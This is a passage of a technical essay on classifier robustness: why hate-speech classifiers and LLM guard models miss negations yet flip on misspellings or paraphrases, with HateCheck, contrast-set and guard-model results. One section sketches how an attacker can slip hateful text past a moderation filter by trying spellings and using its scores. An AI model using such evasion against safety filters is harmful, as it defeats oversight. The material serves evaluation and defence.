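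Some evidence suggests that direction matters inside language models too. In *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied why a rewrite that leaves a task unchanged can turn a correct answer into a wrong one in Qwen3-32B and Gemma 4 31B, while a larger internal change leaves the answer intact. Their model of these failures made successful predictions for held-out kinds of rewrite. In interventions on the models' attention components, directions taken from natural pairs of texts had an advantage over matched random directions. Which directions matter can depend on the input, so there may be no single shift that works on every text. The study covered models that answer questions, not classifiers that screen for harm.

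#### An average that hides the weak points

MAJORITY, which returns whether ones outnumber zeros, shows the same thing with discrete inputs. Take strings of 101 bits. In a string with 51 ones, flipping any of the 51 ones leaves only 50 and changes the output, so the sensitivity is 51. In a string with 50 ones, flipping any of the 51 zeros does the same. Every other string has a sensitivity of zero. About 16% of strings have 50 or 51 ones, so the average sensitivity is about 0.158 × 51, or 8. (Hahn and Rofin put the sensitivity of such nearly balanced strings at n, but a direct count gives about half of that.)

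The average is low compared with the maximum of 101, and transformers learn MAJORITY well. Yet at some strings about half of all possible edits change its output. An attacker can also search for flips that change the output at strings farther from the boundary. Ten chosen flips take a string from 60 ones to 50, while ten random flips remove a net two ones or so on average.

Suppose a classifier has learned MAJORITY on 101-bit strings, but the true label is the first bit. If a string has 60 ones, including the first bit, the classifier labels it correctly. Flipping the first bit changes the true label but not the prediction, which is a missed change. If a string has 51 ones, including the first bit, flipping any of the other 50 ones changes the prediction but not the true label, which is a false flip. The same rule causes both errors because it counts all 101 bits equally, when only the first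 determines the label.

### When a small edit is a large change

The people who build or test a robust classifier can also make errors, because they have to decide which edits are small enough to ignore. Tramèr and colleagues call this problem distance-oracle misalignment.

In their definition, a distance measure is aligned with the true labels if every text is closer to all texts with the same label than to any text with a different label. In symbols, for any x, x₁ and x₂ with O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x),

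dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

If this fails even once, the measure is misaligned.

The number of changed words is a poor measure of how much a sentence's meaning has changed. Adding one word turns "I will hurt you" into "I will not hurt you" and reverses the true label. "Expect a beating from me" is still a threat, but it shares no words with the original and takes five changes to reach. By this measure, the harmless sentence is much closer to the threat than the paraphrase is.

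Suppose a developer wants the classifier to give the same verdict to every text within r word changes of a correctly classified one. If r is 1 or more, the classifier must flag "I will not hurt you", so the requirement forces a missed change. If r is 0, the requirement doesn't cover edited texts, so the classifier can change its verdict on the paraphrase or on a misspelling. Any value of r that covers the paraphrase also covers the negation. Different texts would also need different limits, since it takes one word to cancel a single threat but many to cancel a page of them.

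The same thing happens with images. Tramèr and colleagues took a photograph of a goldfinch and replaced the bird with a pineapple. They also made a second version by adding random noise to the original photograph. People would see a pineapple in the first version and a goldfinch in the second, but both are the same distance from the original, as measured by the total change in pixel values.

For text, Chen and colleagues give an example in which BERT, an early transformer, classified whether two questions were duplicates. The first was "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and the second asked for the main difference between digital and analog. BERT classified them as duplicates with a probability of 92.2%. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in the first question changed the classification to non-duplicate, with a probability of 92.3%. Replacing "difference" with "sameness"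 reversed the question's meaning, but BERT still classified the pair as duplicates, with a probability of 97.6%. Each edit replaced one word, so a limit on the number of words changed could not have allowed one edit and excluded the other.

An aligned distance measure would avoid the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that building one is as hard as building a perfect classifier, because each can be used to build the other.

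- Suppose someone has an aligned distance. They keep one harmful and one harmless text as reference points, and give any new text the label of the nearer one. By the definition, the reference text with the same true label is always nearer, so the label is always right.
- Suppose someone has a perfect classifier. They define the distance between two texts as 0 if the classifier gives them the same label and 1 if it gives them different labels. This distance is aligned.

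So anyone with an aligned distance would not need to train the classifier. However, the lemma concerns perfect alignment over all inputs and does not rule out measures that work well for a limited kind of edit. For example, correcting common misspellings is probably safe for most texts. But when a developer trains a classifier to ignore every edit that a synonym list or sentence-similarity measure classes as harmless, the classifier inherits the mistakes of that list or measure.

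### Why training leaves relevant features unused

The one-cue scorer was built to ignore negation. Jacobsen and colleagues offer a reason why real training might have the same result. Most classifiers are trained to minimise cross-entropy, the logarithmic measure of error described earlier. Once a few features predict the training labels, cross-entropy is already low, and using the other features would reduce it only a little. Jacobsen and colleagues call this narrow learning.

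They make the argument precise with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let y be the label and x the input. Split the information in x into the part z_s that the classifier uses and the part z_n that it does not. Then

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s)

The last term is the information z_n adds about the label once z_s is known. Suppose that harmful and harmless texts are equally common, so the label carries one bit of information. If every training text with a hateful phrase is harmful and every text without one is harmless, the phrase alone supplies the whole bit. The last term is then zero, even if the rest of the text would also be enough to determine the label. Training on cross-entropy therefore does not push the classifier to use the rest of the text, so the classifier has no other evidence to rely on when an edit makes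 the phrase misleading.

To see what a network leaves unused, Jacobsen and colleagues built one that they could run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They combined z_s, the part used for classification, from one image with z_n, the unused part, from another, and reconstructed a picture. It looked like the second image, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities as the first across all 1,000 ImageNet classes. An approximate version of the method worked as well on a standard network. On handwritten digits, a second classifier trained only on z_n did even better than the original, so z_n contained plenty of information about the label.

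In another experiment, they added an easy cue to the training images. Each image had one extra pixel near the left border, and the pixel's position identified the digit. A standard network made no errors on the training images, but it misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which lacked the pixel. In a second version, each digit had its own type of background texture in training and a random one in testing, and the test error rate was 87.8%.

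Jacobsen and colleagues interpret this as too much invariance, because the network had learned to ignore the digit's shape. But removing the pixel doesn't change which digit the image shows. If the network was right with the pixel and wrong without it, the error is a false flip. Changing the digit but leaving the pixel would presumably have produced a missed change. As with the scorer, relying on one cue exposes the network to both errors.

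Their remedy was to add a second classifier during training, trained to predict the label from z_n, and to train the main network to make this prediction impossible. The main network then has to move the label-relevant information into the part it uses. With the same architecture, this reduced the error from 57.1% to 34.7% on the images without the pixel, and from 73.7% to 60.0% on those with random textures. Changing the training objective therefore helped, but many errors remained. These experiments used images, and the planted cues predicted the label perfectly, unlike hateful phrases in text.

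### Two meanings of frequency

Many studies of fragile image classifiers discuss frequencies, often referring to how quickly brightness changes from one part of an image to another. A clear sky has mostly low frequencies, while a finely woven cloth has many high ones. This is different from the frequency involved in spectral bias, the tendency to learn slowly varying functions first, so these studies may not be evidence about that bias.

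A low-frequency function can depend on the high frequencies in an image. For example, a score might add up an image's pixels with signs that alternate like the colors of a chessboard. This score is linear in the pixels, so it varies as slowly as the 10,000-coordinate score did. But it responds most strongly to a chessboard pattern, the finest pattern an image can contain.

In *Frequency maps reveal the correlation between Adversarial Attacks and Implicit Bias*, Basile, Karantzas and colleagues (2023) trained two filters for each image. One kept only the frequencies a network needed to classify the image correctly, and the other kept only those an adversarial version needed to fool the network. The two sets of filters were correlated, although their similarity varied greatly from image to image. This suggests that attacks often work through the same features the network uses to classify images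 correctly, which fits the narrow-learning account. The result does not show how quickly the network's output varies.

A model's accuracy on high or low image frequencies does not reliably predict its robustness either. In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Gavrikov and Keuper (2024) compared 48 models with the same architecture but different training. They measured each model's accuracy on images with the high or low frequencies filtered out, along with other differences from human vision. No single measure explained how well the models performed on new, distorted or adversarial images, and some trends differed between models trained on adversarial examples and the rest.

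### One cause or two

The simplest explanation for both errors is that the classifier relies on the wrong features. It changes its prediction when an edit disturbs those features and keeps it when an edit changes only the features that determine the correct label. The one-cue scorer works this way, and the networks that relied on the planted pixel probably did too.

This account has a geometric version. Suppose the true label is harmful when x₁ > 0, but the classifier flags an input when x₁ + x₂ > 0. The two boundaries cross at 45 degrees. The input (1, 2) is harmful, and the classifier flags it. Lowering x₂ by 3.5 changes only the verdict, and lowering x₁ by 1.5 changes only the true label. A false flip is possible even though the input is about twice as far from the learned boundary as from the true one. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the general point that, for linear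 classifiers, adversarial examples exist when the angle between the boundaries is large, even if the classifier has the larger margin.

Tramèr and colleagues give an example in which the two errors have different causes. Their invented inputs have three kinds of feature.

- The first feature, x₁, is +½ or −½, and its sign is the true label.
- The second, x₂, is +1 or −1. It almost always agrees with the label in the training data, but only because whoever collected the data left out unusual cases.
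- The remaining d features each lean very slightly towards the label, by 1/√d, and are otherwise noise.

A small share of the training labels are wrong, so x₁ does not predict them perfectly. The most accurate classifier for these data also uses the d faint features, with weights on the order of 1/√d. If d is 10,000, the weights are about 0.01, as in the earlier example, and a shift of a few hundredths in every faint feature can produce a false flip. A classifier that uses only x₂ makes the opposite error. No shift smaller than 1 changes its output, so the output stays the same when a shift of slightly more than ½ in x₁ reverses the true label.

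False flips can occur even when every feature is good. Frei, Vardi and colleagues studied data that form well-separated clusters, each with its own label, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023). They prove that gradient descent with very small steps leads a two-layer network to a solution that classifies new inputs well but is easy to fool, even though a robust network exists for the same data. *Feature Averaging* (2024) attributes this kind of weakness to gradient descent averaging the features, since the average is easier to disturb than the separate features.

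A simplified case shows how much averaging can reduce robustness. Suppose nine harmful and nine harmless clusters have centres at distance 100 from the origin and at right angles to one another. If a classifier assigns each input the label of the nearest centre, an input at the centre of a harmful cluster must move about 71 units before its label changes. An averaging classifier instead adds up the input's similarity to the nine harmful centres and subtracts its similarity to the nine harmless ones. Its label then changes if the same input moves about 24 units, slightly away from every harmful centre and slightly towards every harmless one.

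Calling the average a "wrong feature" would mean only that the learned boundary is in the wrong place, which is true of every error by definition. The single-cause account is more informative if it means that the same feature causes both errors. That version covers the scorer but not the examples from Tramèr et al. and Frei et al.

The two accounts also make different predictions about repairs. If one feature causes both errors, a classifier that stops relying on it should make fewer of each. If different features are responsible, training against false flips may shift weight from the fragile features to the overly robust ones, and so increase missed changes. Tramèr and colleagues found such an increase on handwritten digits, but a misaligned distance would also have produced it, so the result does not decide between the two accounts.

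In text, each account may explain different failures. A classifier that gets both "don't hate" and "haet" wrong probably makes both errors because it looks for a phrase. If it fails only when a search has replaced a dozen words with synonyms, the more likely cause is that it adds up many weak cues, and training it on negation would not remove those cues.

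## Hand-written tests that catch both errors in the same classifier

HateCheck is a collection of hand-written test sentences for hate speech classifiers. It includes both negated and misspelt hate, so it can show whether real systems make both errors. In *HATECHECK*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used it to test four systems, two of them commercial products. Three of the four often failed on both kinds of text.

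### How HateCheck works

HateCheck uses functional testing, a method from software engineering that checks each of a program's functions separately. It consists of 29 tests, each covering one kind of text. Eighteen contain hateful texts, such as threats, slurs and hate phrased as a question, and the other 11 contain non-hateful texts that resemble hateful ones. The researchers chose the tests from 59 candidates drawn from earlier studies and interviews with 21 employees of 16 organisations that deal with online hate. Several interviewees worried that moderation systems flag people who quote abuse to condemn it, so two tests cover this kind of counter-speech.

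The researchers wrote each non-hateful text to contrast with a hateful one, changing as little as possible. For example, "I love immigrants" contrasts with "I hate immigrants". A system that flags both as hateful has missed a change. Five of the hateful tests check for false flips. Their texts express hate with swapped letters, missing letters, missing spaces between words, extra spaces between letters, or "leet" spellings, in which digits replace letters (as in "h4te").

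Under HateCheck's policy, a text is hateful if it abuses a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. The test sentence "I will hurt you" is labeled non-hateful because it mentions no group. Under the threat classifier's policy, the same sentence would be harmful.

Most of the texts come from templates, which the researchers filled in with the names of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. The initial set had 3,901 texts. Five trained annotators checked each one, and at least four of the five agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the texts. Fleiss' kappa was 0.93. The researchers removed the 22 texts with less agreement, along with everything else from the same templates, which left 3,728. Because the annotators agreed so closely, a classifier's error on these texts is very unlikely to reflect a dispute about the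 policy.

### Four systems and their scores

Two of the systems were versions of BERT that the researchers trained on collections of Twitter posts, one compiled by Davidson and colleagues and the other by Founta and colleagues. The third was Perspective, which they tested in December 2020, using its score for identity attacks and a threshold of 0.5. The fourth was SiftNinja, a moderation service from Two Hat, which they tested in January 2021. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on some of the tests.

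| Test | Right verdict | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit hate ("I hate immigrants") | hateful | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
| Negated praise ("Immigrant lives do not matter") | hateful | 85.0 | 60.7 | 96.4 | 2.9 |
| Negated hate ("No Muslim deserves to die") | non-hateful | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | non-hateful | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
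| Hate with swapped letters | hateful | 69.9 | 58.6 | 88.7 | 11.3 |
| Hate with missing letters | hateful | 59.3 | 47.9 | 74.3 | 0.0 |
| Hate with missing spaces | hateful | 68.1 | 51.1 | 80.1 | 13.5 |
| Hate with extra spaces | hateful | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| Hate in leet spelling | hateful | 48.0 | 43.9 | 68.2 | 16.2 |

Perspective flagged nearly all explicit hate, but it also flagged most of the counter-speech and all but 5 of the 133 sentences that negate hate. It missed almost a third of the hate in leet spelling. At a single threshold, it kept flagging sentences after a few words had reversed their meaning and stopped flagging many others after a change of spelling.

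As with the invented threat scores, moving the threshold could not have fixed both errors, because about 96% of the negated hate scored 0.5 or higher and 32% of the hate written in leetspeak scored below 0.5.

Both errors require the classifier to have judged the original text correctly, but these scores are for whole tests, not for pairs of texts. Perspective probably got most of the originals right, since it was over 95% accurate on 11 of the 18 hateful tests, so this matters little for it. The problem is much greater for SiftNinja, which caught only 7.9% of explicit hate. It would probably have missed the misspelt hateful sentences even without the misspellings, so its low scores on them are weak evidence about how misspellings affect it. Its 96.2% on negated hate isn't evidence that it handles negation either, because a program that never flags anything would score 100%.

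Overall accuracy doesn't show any of this. It was 76.6% for Perspective, 63.2% and 60.2% for the BERT models, and 33.2% for SiftNinja. Since 68.8% of the texts are hateful, a program that flagged every text would have beaten every model except Perspective.

### What the systems did with negation

HateCheck has one test where negation turns praise into hate and another where negation makes a hateful statement harmless. For three of the systems, the accuracies on these two tests add up to about 100%.

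| System | Negated praise flagged (correctly) | Negated hate flagged (wrongly) | Sum of the two accuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Davidson) | 85.0% | 87.2% | 97.8% |
| BERT (Founta) | 60.7% | 88.0% | 72.7% |
| Perspective | 96.4% | 96.2% | 100.2% |
| SiftNinja | 2.9% | 3.8% | 99.1% |

If a system flags the same share q of the texts in both tests, its accuracy is q on the hateful texts and 1 − q on the harmless ones, so the two accuracies add up to 100%. A sum near 100% therefore means that the system flagged hateful negated sentences about as often as harmless ones.

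This would happen if a system ignored negation and the remaining words looked equally hateful to it in both tests. They should not, because without their negations the examples in the first table become "Immigrant lives do matter" and "Muslims deserve to die". A system that ignored negation but judged the remaining words correctly would get both tests wrong, and its accuracies would add up to 0.

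Other tests suggest that the three systems reached the same sum in different ways. SiftNinja flagged almost nothing. The first BERT model flagged 79.4% of neutral statements that merely mention a group, so the mention alone was probably enough to trigger a flag. Perspective flagged only 15.9% of neutral statements and 46.0% of positive ones, but 96.4% of negated praise. Perspective seems to have treated negation as a sign of hate, as an additive scorer does if it gives negation a positive weight.

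The second BERT model, whose sum is furthest from 100%, seems the most likely to have given negation too little weight. It flagged negated hate much more often than negated praise, as we would expect if its predictions depended mainly on the other words in the sentences.

These readings are tentative because the two tests do not use matched pairs. "Immigrant lives do not matter" and "No Muslim deserves to die" differ in nearly every word, so something other than negation could explain the numbers.

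### Changing only the group

HateCheck contains one matched comparison. It repeats the same 421 texts for each of the seven groups, changing only the group's name, which does not affect the true label.

The BERT model trained on the Davidson data classified 73.9% of the texts correctly when they were about gay people, but only 34.9% when they were about women. Changing the group therefore produced a false flip, turning a correct verdict into a wrong one, for at least 39% of the texts. The share could be higher because other texts may have changed from wrong to right. The model trained on the Founta data was least accurate on texts about disabled people, at 37.1%, compared with 74.3% for gay people. The two models have the same architecture, so the training data probably explains why they are weakest on different groups. Perspective's accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for every group.

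HateCheck includes slurs that members of a group use about themselves in a friendly way. The first BERT model also wrongly flagged every such use of three slurs and correctly passed every such use of a fourth, so it seems to have judged these sentences by the slur alone.

### Contrast sets

Gardner and colleagues designed contrast sets to keep each original text together with its edited versions. They recommend that the people who built a dataset first list the abilities it should test, such as understanding the order of events, and then slightly edit texts from its test set, usually in a way that changes the right answer. The editors avoid looking at a model's answers while they work, because they might otherwise write texts that exploit one model's quirks. For most datasets, each edit took one to three minutes, so a thousand edits took roughly 17 to 50 hours.

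The main measure is consistency, the share of contrast sets on which a model gets the original and every edited version right. A classifier that misses the change in every contrast pair has 50% accuracy but 0% consistency.

Gardner and colleagues wrote contrast sets for ten datasets, none of them about harmful text. The models, among the best of their time, all did worse on the edited texts than on the original test sets. Scores dropped by between 4.6 points, on a dataset about arguments for and against a claim, and 25.7 points, on a reading test that involves arithmetic. The edited texts were not much harder for people. On film reviews, for example, the researchers scored 94.3% on the originals and 93.9% on the edited versions.

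BERT's accuracy on those film reviews fell from 93.8% to 84.2%, and it got both versions right in only 77.8% of the 488 pairs. In 6.4% it got only the edited version right. In nearly all of the remaining 15.8% it must have got only the original right, if the originals were about as easy as the rest of the test set. If every edit reversed the correct label, BERT gave both versions the same label whenever it got exactly one right, which was in about 22% of the pairs. Many of these edits were larger than adding a "not". In one review, the film "fails miserably to create any meaningful connection" before the edit and "creates a deep connection" after it.

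A program that analyses grammar did far worse. In "They demanded talks with local US commanders", the phrase starting with "with" describes the talks, but in "They demanded talks with great urgency" it describes the demanding. The program scored 95.7% on a standard benchmark but analysed both sentences correctly in only 17.3% of such pairs. It almost always gave "demanded talks with" the same reading, whatever words followed. Sentences that depend on this distinction are rare enough that ordinary testing might never have revealed the problem.

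### Which gaps have closed

The HateCheck and contrast-set results date from 2020 and early 2021. *MULTILINGUAL HATECHECK* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the tests to ten more languages, with 36,582 texts that native speakers wrote or adapted. The researchers tested a multilingual transformer they had trained on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. It correctly classified only 10.0% of negated hate as non-hateful in Hindi and 43.6% in Mandarin, and the other languages fell in between. Its accuracies on negated praise and negated hate again added up to about 100% in most languages.

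Misspellings affected this model much less. In Portuguese, it caught 94.3% of hate with swapped letters, compared with 83.6% of explicit hate in normal spelling. It did worse on Arabic written in the chat alphabet called Arabizi, catching 60.9% of hate, compared with 82.9% of explicit hate in Arabic script. A classifier can therefore miss most changes without being equally prone to false flips, at least for the misspellings tested.

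A year later, two of the gaps had largely closed in English. In *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection*, Das, Pandey and Mukherjee (2023) gave the HateCheck texts and a definition of hate speech to GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT, and asked for a yes or no.

| Test (English) | Perspective, 2020 | GPT-3.5, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Negated praise | 96.4% | 100% |
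| Negated hate | 3.8% | 91.0% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 15.6% | 41.0% |
| Counter-speech that refers to hate | 18.4% | 59.6% |
| Reclaimed slurs | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Hate with swapped letters | 88.7% | 100% |
| Hate in leet spelling | 68.2% | 100% |

GPT-3.5 got 91% or more right on both negation tests, so its classifications depended on what the negation applied to. However, HateCheck's texts were already public, and some may have been in its training data. Counter-speech remained difficult, and the progress on negation did not extend to Hindi or Arabic, where GPT-3.5 correctly labeled only 33.6% and 40.7% of negated hate as non-hateful.

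GPT-3.5 also made false flips on edits that HateCheck does not contain. Das and colleagues used a second set of tests on hateful sentences containing emojis. It caught 98.9% of sentences such as "I find all immigrants disgusting", but only 63.9% of similar sentences with a cheerful emoji. GPT-3.5 is now several generations old, so later models may have closed these gaps too.

#### Audits of commercial services

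*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited moderation services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as Perspective, between March and August 2024. It used large existing datasets, whose texts are more varied than HateCheck's but mostly lack matched pairs. Error rates depended heavily on the dataset. Perspective missed 75.4% of the hate in ToxiGen, a largely machine-written collection of implicit hate, and wrongly flagged 1.2% of the other texts. On HateXplain, which contains short and mostly explicit posts, it missed 20.6% of the hate and wrongly flagged 42.3% of the other texts.

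The auditors also read about 2,000 errors from these two datasets and sorted them by cause. Negation accounted for at most 5% of any service's false alarms, and spelling for at most 3% of its missed hate. The auditors concluded that negation and spelling seem to cause these services fewer problems than implicit hate does. But the audit doesn't show that the services have closed the gap on negation, because negation can cause a small share of the errors even when a service gets every negated sentence wrong. Suppose a service wrongly flags 200 of 1,000 non-hateful texts, including all 10 that negate hate. Negation then accounts for only 5% of its false alarms.

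For one part of the audit, the auditors created matched texts by taking nearly 35,000 sentences that mention a marginalised group and replacing the group's name with that of the corresponding majority group. Sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher on average than their matched versions, on a scale from 0 to 1. A difference of that size can easily push a harmless sentence over the threshold, but the auditors didn't measure how often the verdict changed. OpenAI's service had the smallest differences overall.

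Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that runs Perspective, will close the service after 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody will be able to repeat the HateCheck tests on it. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw retrained the model without labelling the versions separately, so the 2020 figures may already have been out of date for years. They cite a study in which a later version rescored a well-known collection of prompts. About 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. To preserve some record of the service, they have published its scores for 5.9 million texts.

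### Limits of tests written in advance

HateCheck's texts are short, averaging about nine words. Negation is easier to spot in a nine-word sentence than in a long message, where the words that cancel a threat may be several sentences away. Long texts can also cause failures that short tests never trigger. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues report that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input. A retraction after that point could not have changed the score of a text with a hateful opening.

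The texts are also less varied than their number suggests. The 133 examples of negated hate come from only 19 sentence templates if the researchers filled in each template with all seven groups. A classifier could do well on those 19 and still mishandle other uses of "not", such as "I will not rest until I hurt you".

Röttger and colleagues excluded texts whose labels people dispute. They left out humour, for example, because whether a joke is hateful often depends on the reader's values. They also left out texts that make sense only if the reader knows the surrounding conversation or who is speaking. These exclusions make a classifier's errors on HateCheck hard to dispute, but they limit the tests to cases where the true boundary is clear.

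HateCheck and contrast sets can reveal a classifier's weaknesses but can't prove that it has none, as their designers acknowledge. Röttger and colleagues therefore treat HateCheck as a supplement to tests on real posts. A good score is even weaker evidence if developers have trained the classifier on similar sentences.

This limit matters especially for false flips, because HateCheck's misspellings are fixed in advance. Perspective missed an average of about 23% of the texts across the five spelling tests. Someone trying to get a hateful message past it could try one spelling after another and would need only one to work. If each attempt had an independent 23% chance of success, five attempts would succeed with a probability of

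1 − 0.77⁵ ≈ 0.73

Real attempts are not independent, because a message that is easy to recognise in one spelling is probably easier to recognise in others. But an attacker can make far more than five attempts and can use the classifier's scores to choose which word to alter next.

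## Measurements on guard models and LLM judges

HateCheck covers only hate speech, while guard models check for many other kinds of harm and often screen a chatbot's responses instead of users' posts. Researchers who evaluate chatbots also use language models, called LLM judges, to decide whether a response is harmful. The same model can be both a guard model and a judge, as Llama Guard 3 is in the studies below.

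Most measurements on these models are of false flips. There is less evidence on missed changes, and much of it comes from harmless texts that resemble harmful ones.

### Paraphrases of a chatbot's response

In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) measured how often rewording a chatbot's response changes a guard model's verdict. They tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama Guard 3, IBM's Granite Guardian 3.1 and Google's ShieldGemma. The score is the model's probability that a response is safe, so a score below the 0.5 threshold means "harmful", the reverse of the earlier examples.

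In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" scored 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" scored 0.41. Both are refusals, so the verdict should not have flipped for the second.

A larger-scale test used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to write responses to ToxiGen prompts, paraphrase them, and check whether each paraphrase kept the original meaning. The label flip rate is the share of original responses for which at least one paraphrase gets a different verdict. It was calculated separately for three bands of the original score.

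| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0 to 0.25) | Ambiguous (0.25 to 0.75) | Confidently safe (0.75 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

Flips in the ambiguous band are unsurprising, since a small change in score can cross the threshold. Flips in the confidently unsafe band are more worrying because the model's confidence was high, yet at least a third of the responses had a paraphrase that reversed the verdict, compared with fewer than 1% in the confidently safe band.

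The one-cue scorer described earlier would produce the same imbalance, because a paraphrase can easily remove a hateful phrase but seldom adds one to a harmless response. The experiment did not test this possible explanation.

Pinneri and Louizos also wrote a set of refusals by hand and scored them after many different prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "Let's move on to another topic, shall we?" an average score of 0.96. But after at least one prompt, this sentence scored 0.98 lower than a standard refusal, so its score must have been close to zero. The sentence is harmless whatever the user asked. The guard model is instructed to judge only the response, but it also receives the prompt, which evidently affected the verdict.

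### What the label flip rate counts

If all the paraphrases keep the true label, a flip means the model misclassified at least one text in the set, but doesn't show which. A set also counts as flipped if the model wrongly called the original unsafe and correctly called a paraphrase safe. Because one changed label is enough for a set to count as flipped, the flip rate rises with the number of paraphrases.

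The paper doesn't give the number of responses in each band, but its percentages suggest that some bands contain few. Another table divides the responses only at 0.5. Of those that Llama Guard 3 8B scored below 0.5, 59.09% flipped, and the smallest group that can produce this figure is 22 responses with 13 flips. The figures for the other five models could likewise come from groups of 11 to 59 responses. Multiples of these sizes would also fit, but only about one in nine two-decimal percentages can come from a group of fewer than 60, so all six are unlikely to do so by chance. The 50% for Llama Guard 3 8B in the confidently unsafe band is therefore probably based on 22 responses or fewer.

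The confidently safe band is far bigger. For Granite Guardian 8B, it must contain more than 1,500 responses, because a single flip in 1,500 would be a rate of 0.07%, above the 0.06% in the table.

Temperature scaling shows how misleading the bands can be. It divides a score's log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant. If the constant is 5, a score of 0.02 becomes 0.31, while 0.5 stays at 0.5. No score crosses the threshold, so no verdict changes. Yet when Pinneri and Louizos applied the method to ShieldGemma 9B, the average flip rate over the three bands fell from 29.8% to 1.1%. They explain that the responses had only moved between bands.

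#### Whether the paraphrases keep the meaning

The model that wrote the paraphrases also approved them. Pinneri and Louizos tested its judgement on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it approved, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Accepting only its most confident approvals raised this to 92% but kept fewer than 7% of the very similar pairs.

The 64% probably understates the quality of the paraphrases, because only about a quarter of the test pairs were very similar. The filter correctly approved 57% of those pairs and wrongly approved about 10% of the rest. If 90% of the candidate paraphrases were good, only about 2% of the approved ones would be bad, though a single bad paraphrase can flip a set.

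Some of the paper's examples change the meaning of the original sentence. One turns "Don't let anyone in" into "Prevent any unauthorized access". Llama Guard 3 8B scored the first sentence 0.21 and the second 0.90. If the first is a hostile remark about immigrants, which is plausible in a dataset about minority groups, and the second is routine security advice, the model was right to score them differently.

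### Training a guard model to be consistent

Pinneri and Louizos then trained the six models to give all the paraphrases in a set similar scores. For each set, they calculated a target p̂ from the model's own scores p₁ to pₙ and adjusted the model to reduce the average distance from it:

(1/n) Σ |pᵢ − p̂|

This needs no human labels, so the result depends on the target. Suppose five versions of a harmful response score 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.95 and 0.95, and the model is right about the first three and wrong about the other two. Their mean is 0.51, so training towards it would pull all five scores just above the threshold, making the model consistent but wrong about every version.

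In the experiments, training towards the mean often produced the lowest flip rates, but it also pushed scores upwards, leaving some models with no responses in the confidently unsafe band. Accuracy on BeaverTails, a collection of responses with human safety labels, fell by 0.7% on average for the larger models and 1.3% for the smaller ones. Pinneri and Louizos call such a model "robust in a trivial sense", since its lower flip rate comes from leaning towards calling everything safe. A model that called everything safe would never flip, but it would miss every change that made a harmless response harmful.

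Training towards the median had similar problems, so they designed a target that depends on how the scores in a set are spread.

- If a few versions score much higher than the rest, the target is low, for example the 25th percentile. In the invented set this is 0.20, and all five verdicts become correct.
- If a few versions score much lower than the rest, the target is high, for example the 75th percentile.
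- If the spread is roughly even, the target is slightly below the middle, for example the 40th percentile.

The target therefore follows the majority of the scores. If the model wrongly rates most versions of a harmful response as safe, this training raises the few correct scores toward the wrong ones.

#### Gains and losses

With this target, the average flip rate over the three bands fell by between 45% and 81%, depending on the model. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it fell from 44.5% to 24.7%. Accuracy on BeaverTails rose in five of the six models and was almost unchanged in the sixth. ShieldGemma 9B became more consistent, but its accuracy rose only from 47.7% to 49.1%.

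The averages give each band equal weight, even though one band is much larger than the others. The results are less encouraging when the responses are split at a score of 0.5. The flip rate fell in all six models for responses that scored below 0.5, but rose in five of the six for those that scored 0.5 or more. For Llama Guard 3 8B, it fell from 59.1% to 50.0% below the threshold and rose from 0.54% to 1.59% at or above it.

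Because most responses score above 0.5, the small increase may outweigh the large decrease. Suppose that 22 of 2,000 responses scored below 0.5 before training. Then about 13 of these and about 11 of the others flipped, 24 in total. After training, the responses above the threshold alone would produce about 31 flips. The group sizes are inferred from rounded percentages, but if they are roughly right, training increased the number of responses whose verdict depended on wording. Most of the extra flips would be false alarms.

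Pinneri and Louizos also tested the models on four styles absent from the training data: Shakespearean, legalese, overly dramatic and pirate talk. Fourteen of the 18 flip rates fell, including all six in the confidently unsafe band. Three of the four that rose were in the confidently safe band, where a flip means that the model judged the restyled response harmful after confidently judging the original safe. In that band, the rate rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for Llama Guard 3 8B and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian 8B. The rate for Granite Guardian 2B fell from 49.4% but was still 30.3%.

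After training, the sentences in the security example scored 0.12 ("Don't let anyone in") and 0.44 ("Prevent any unauthorized access"), so both counted as unsafe. This removed the flip, but if the second sentence is harmless, the two should have different labels, and the result is a missed change.

### A change of style

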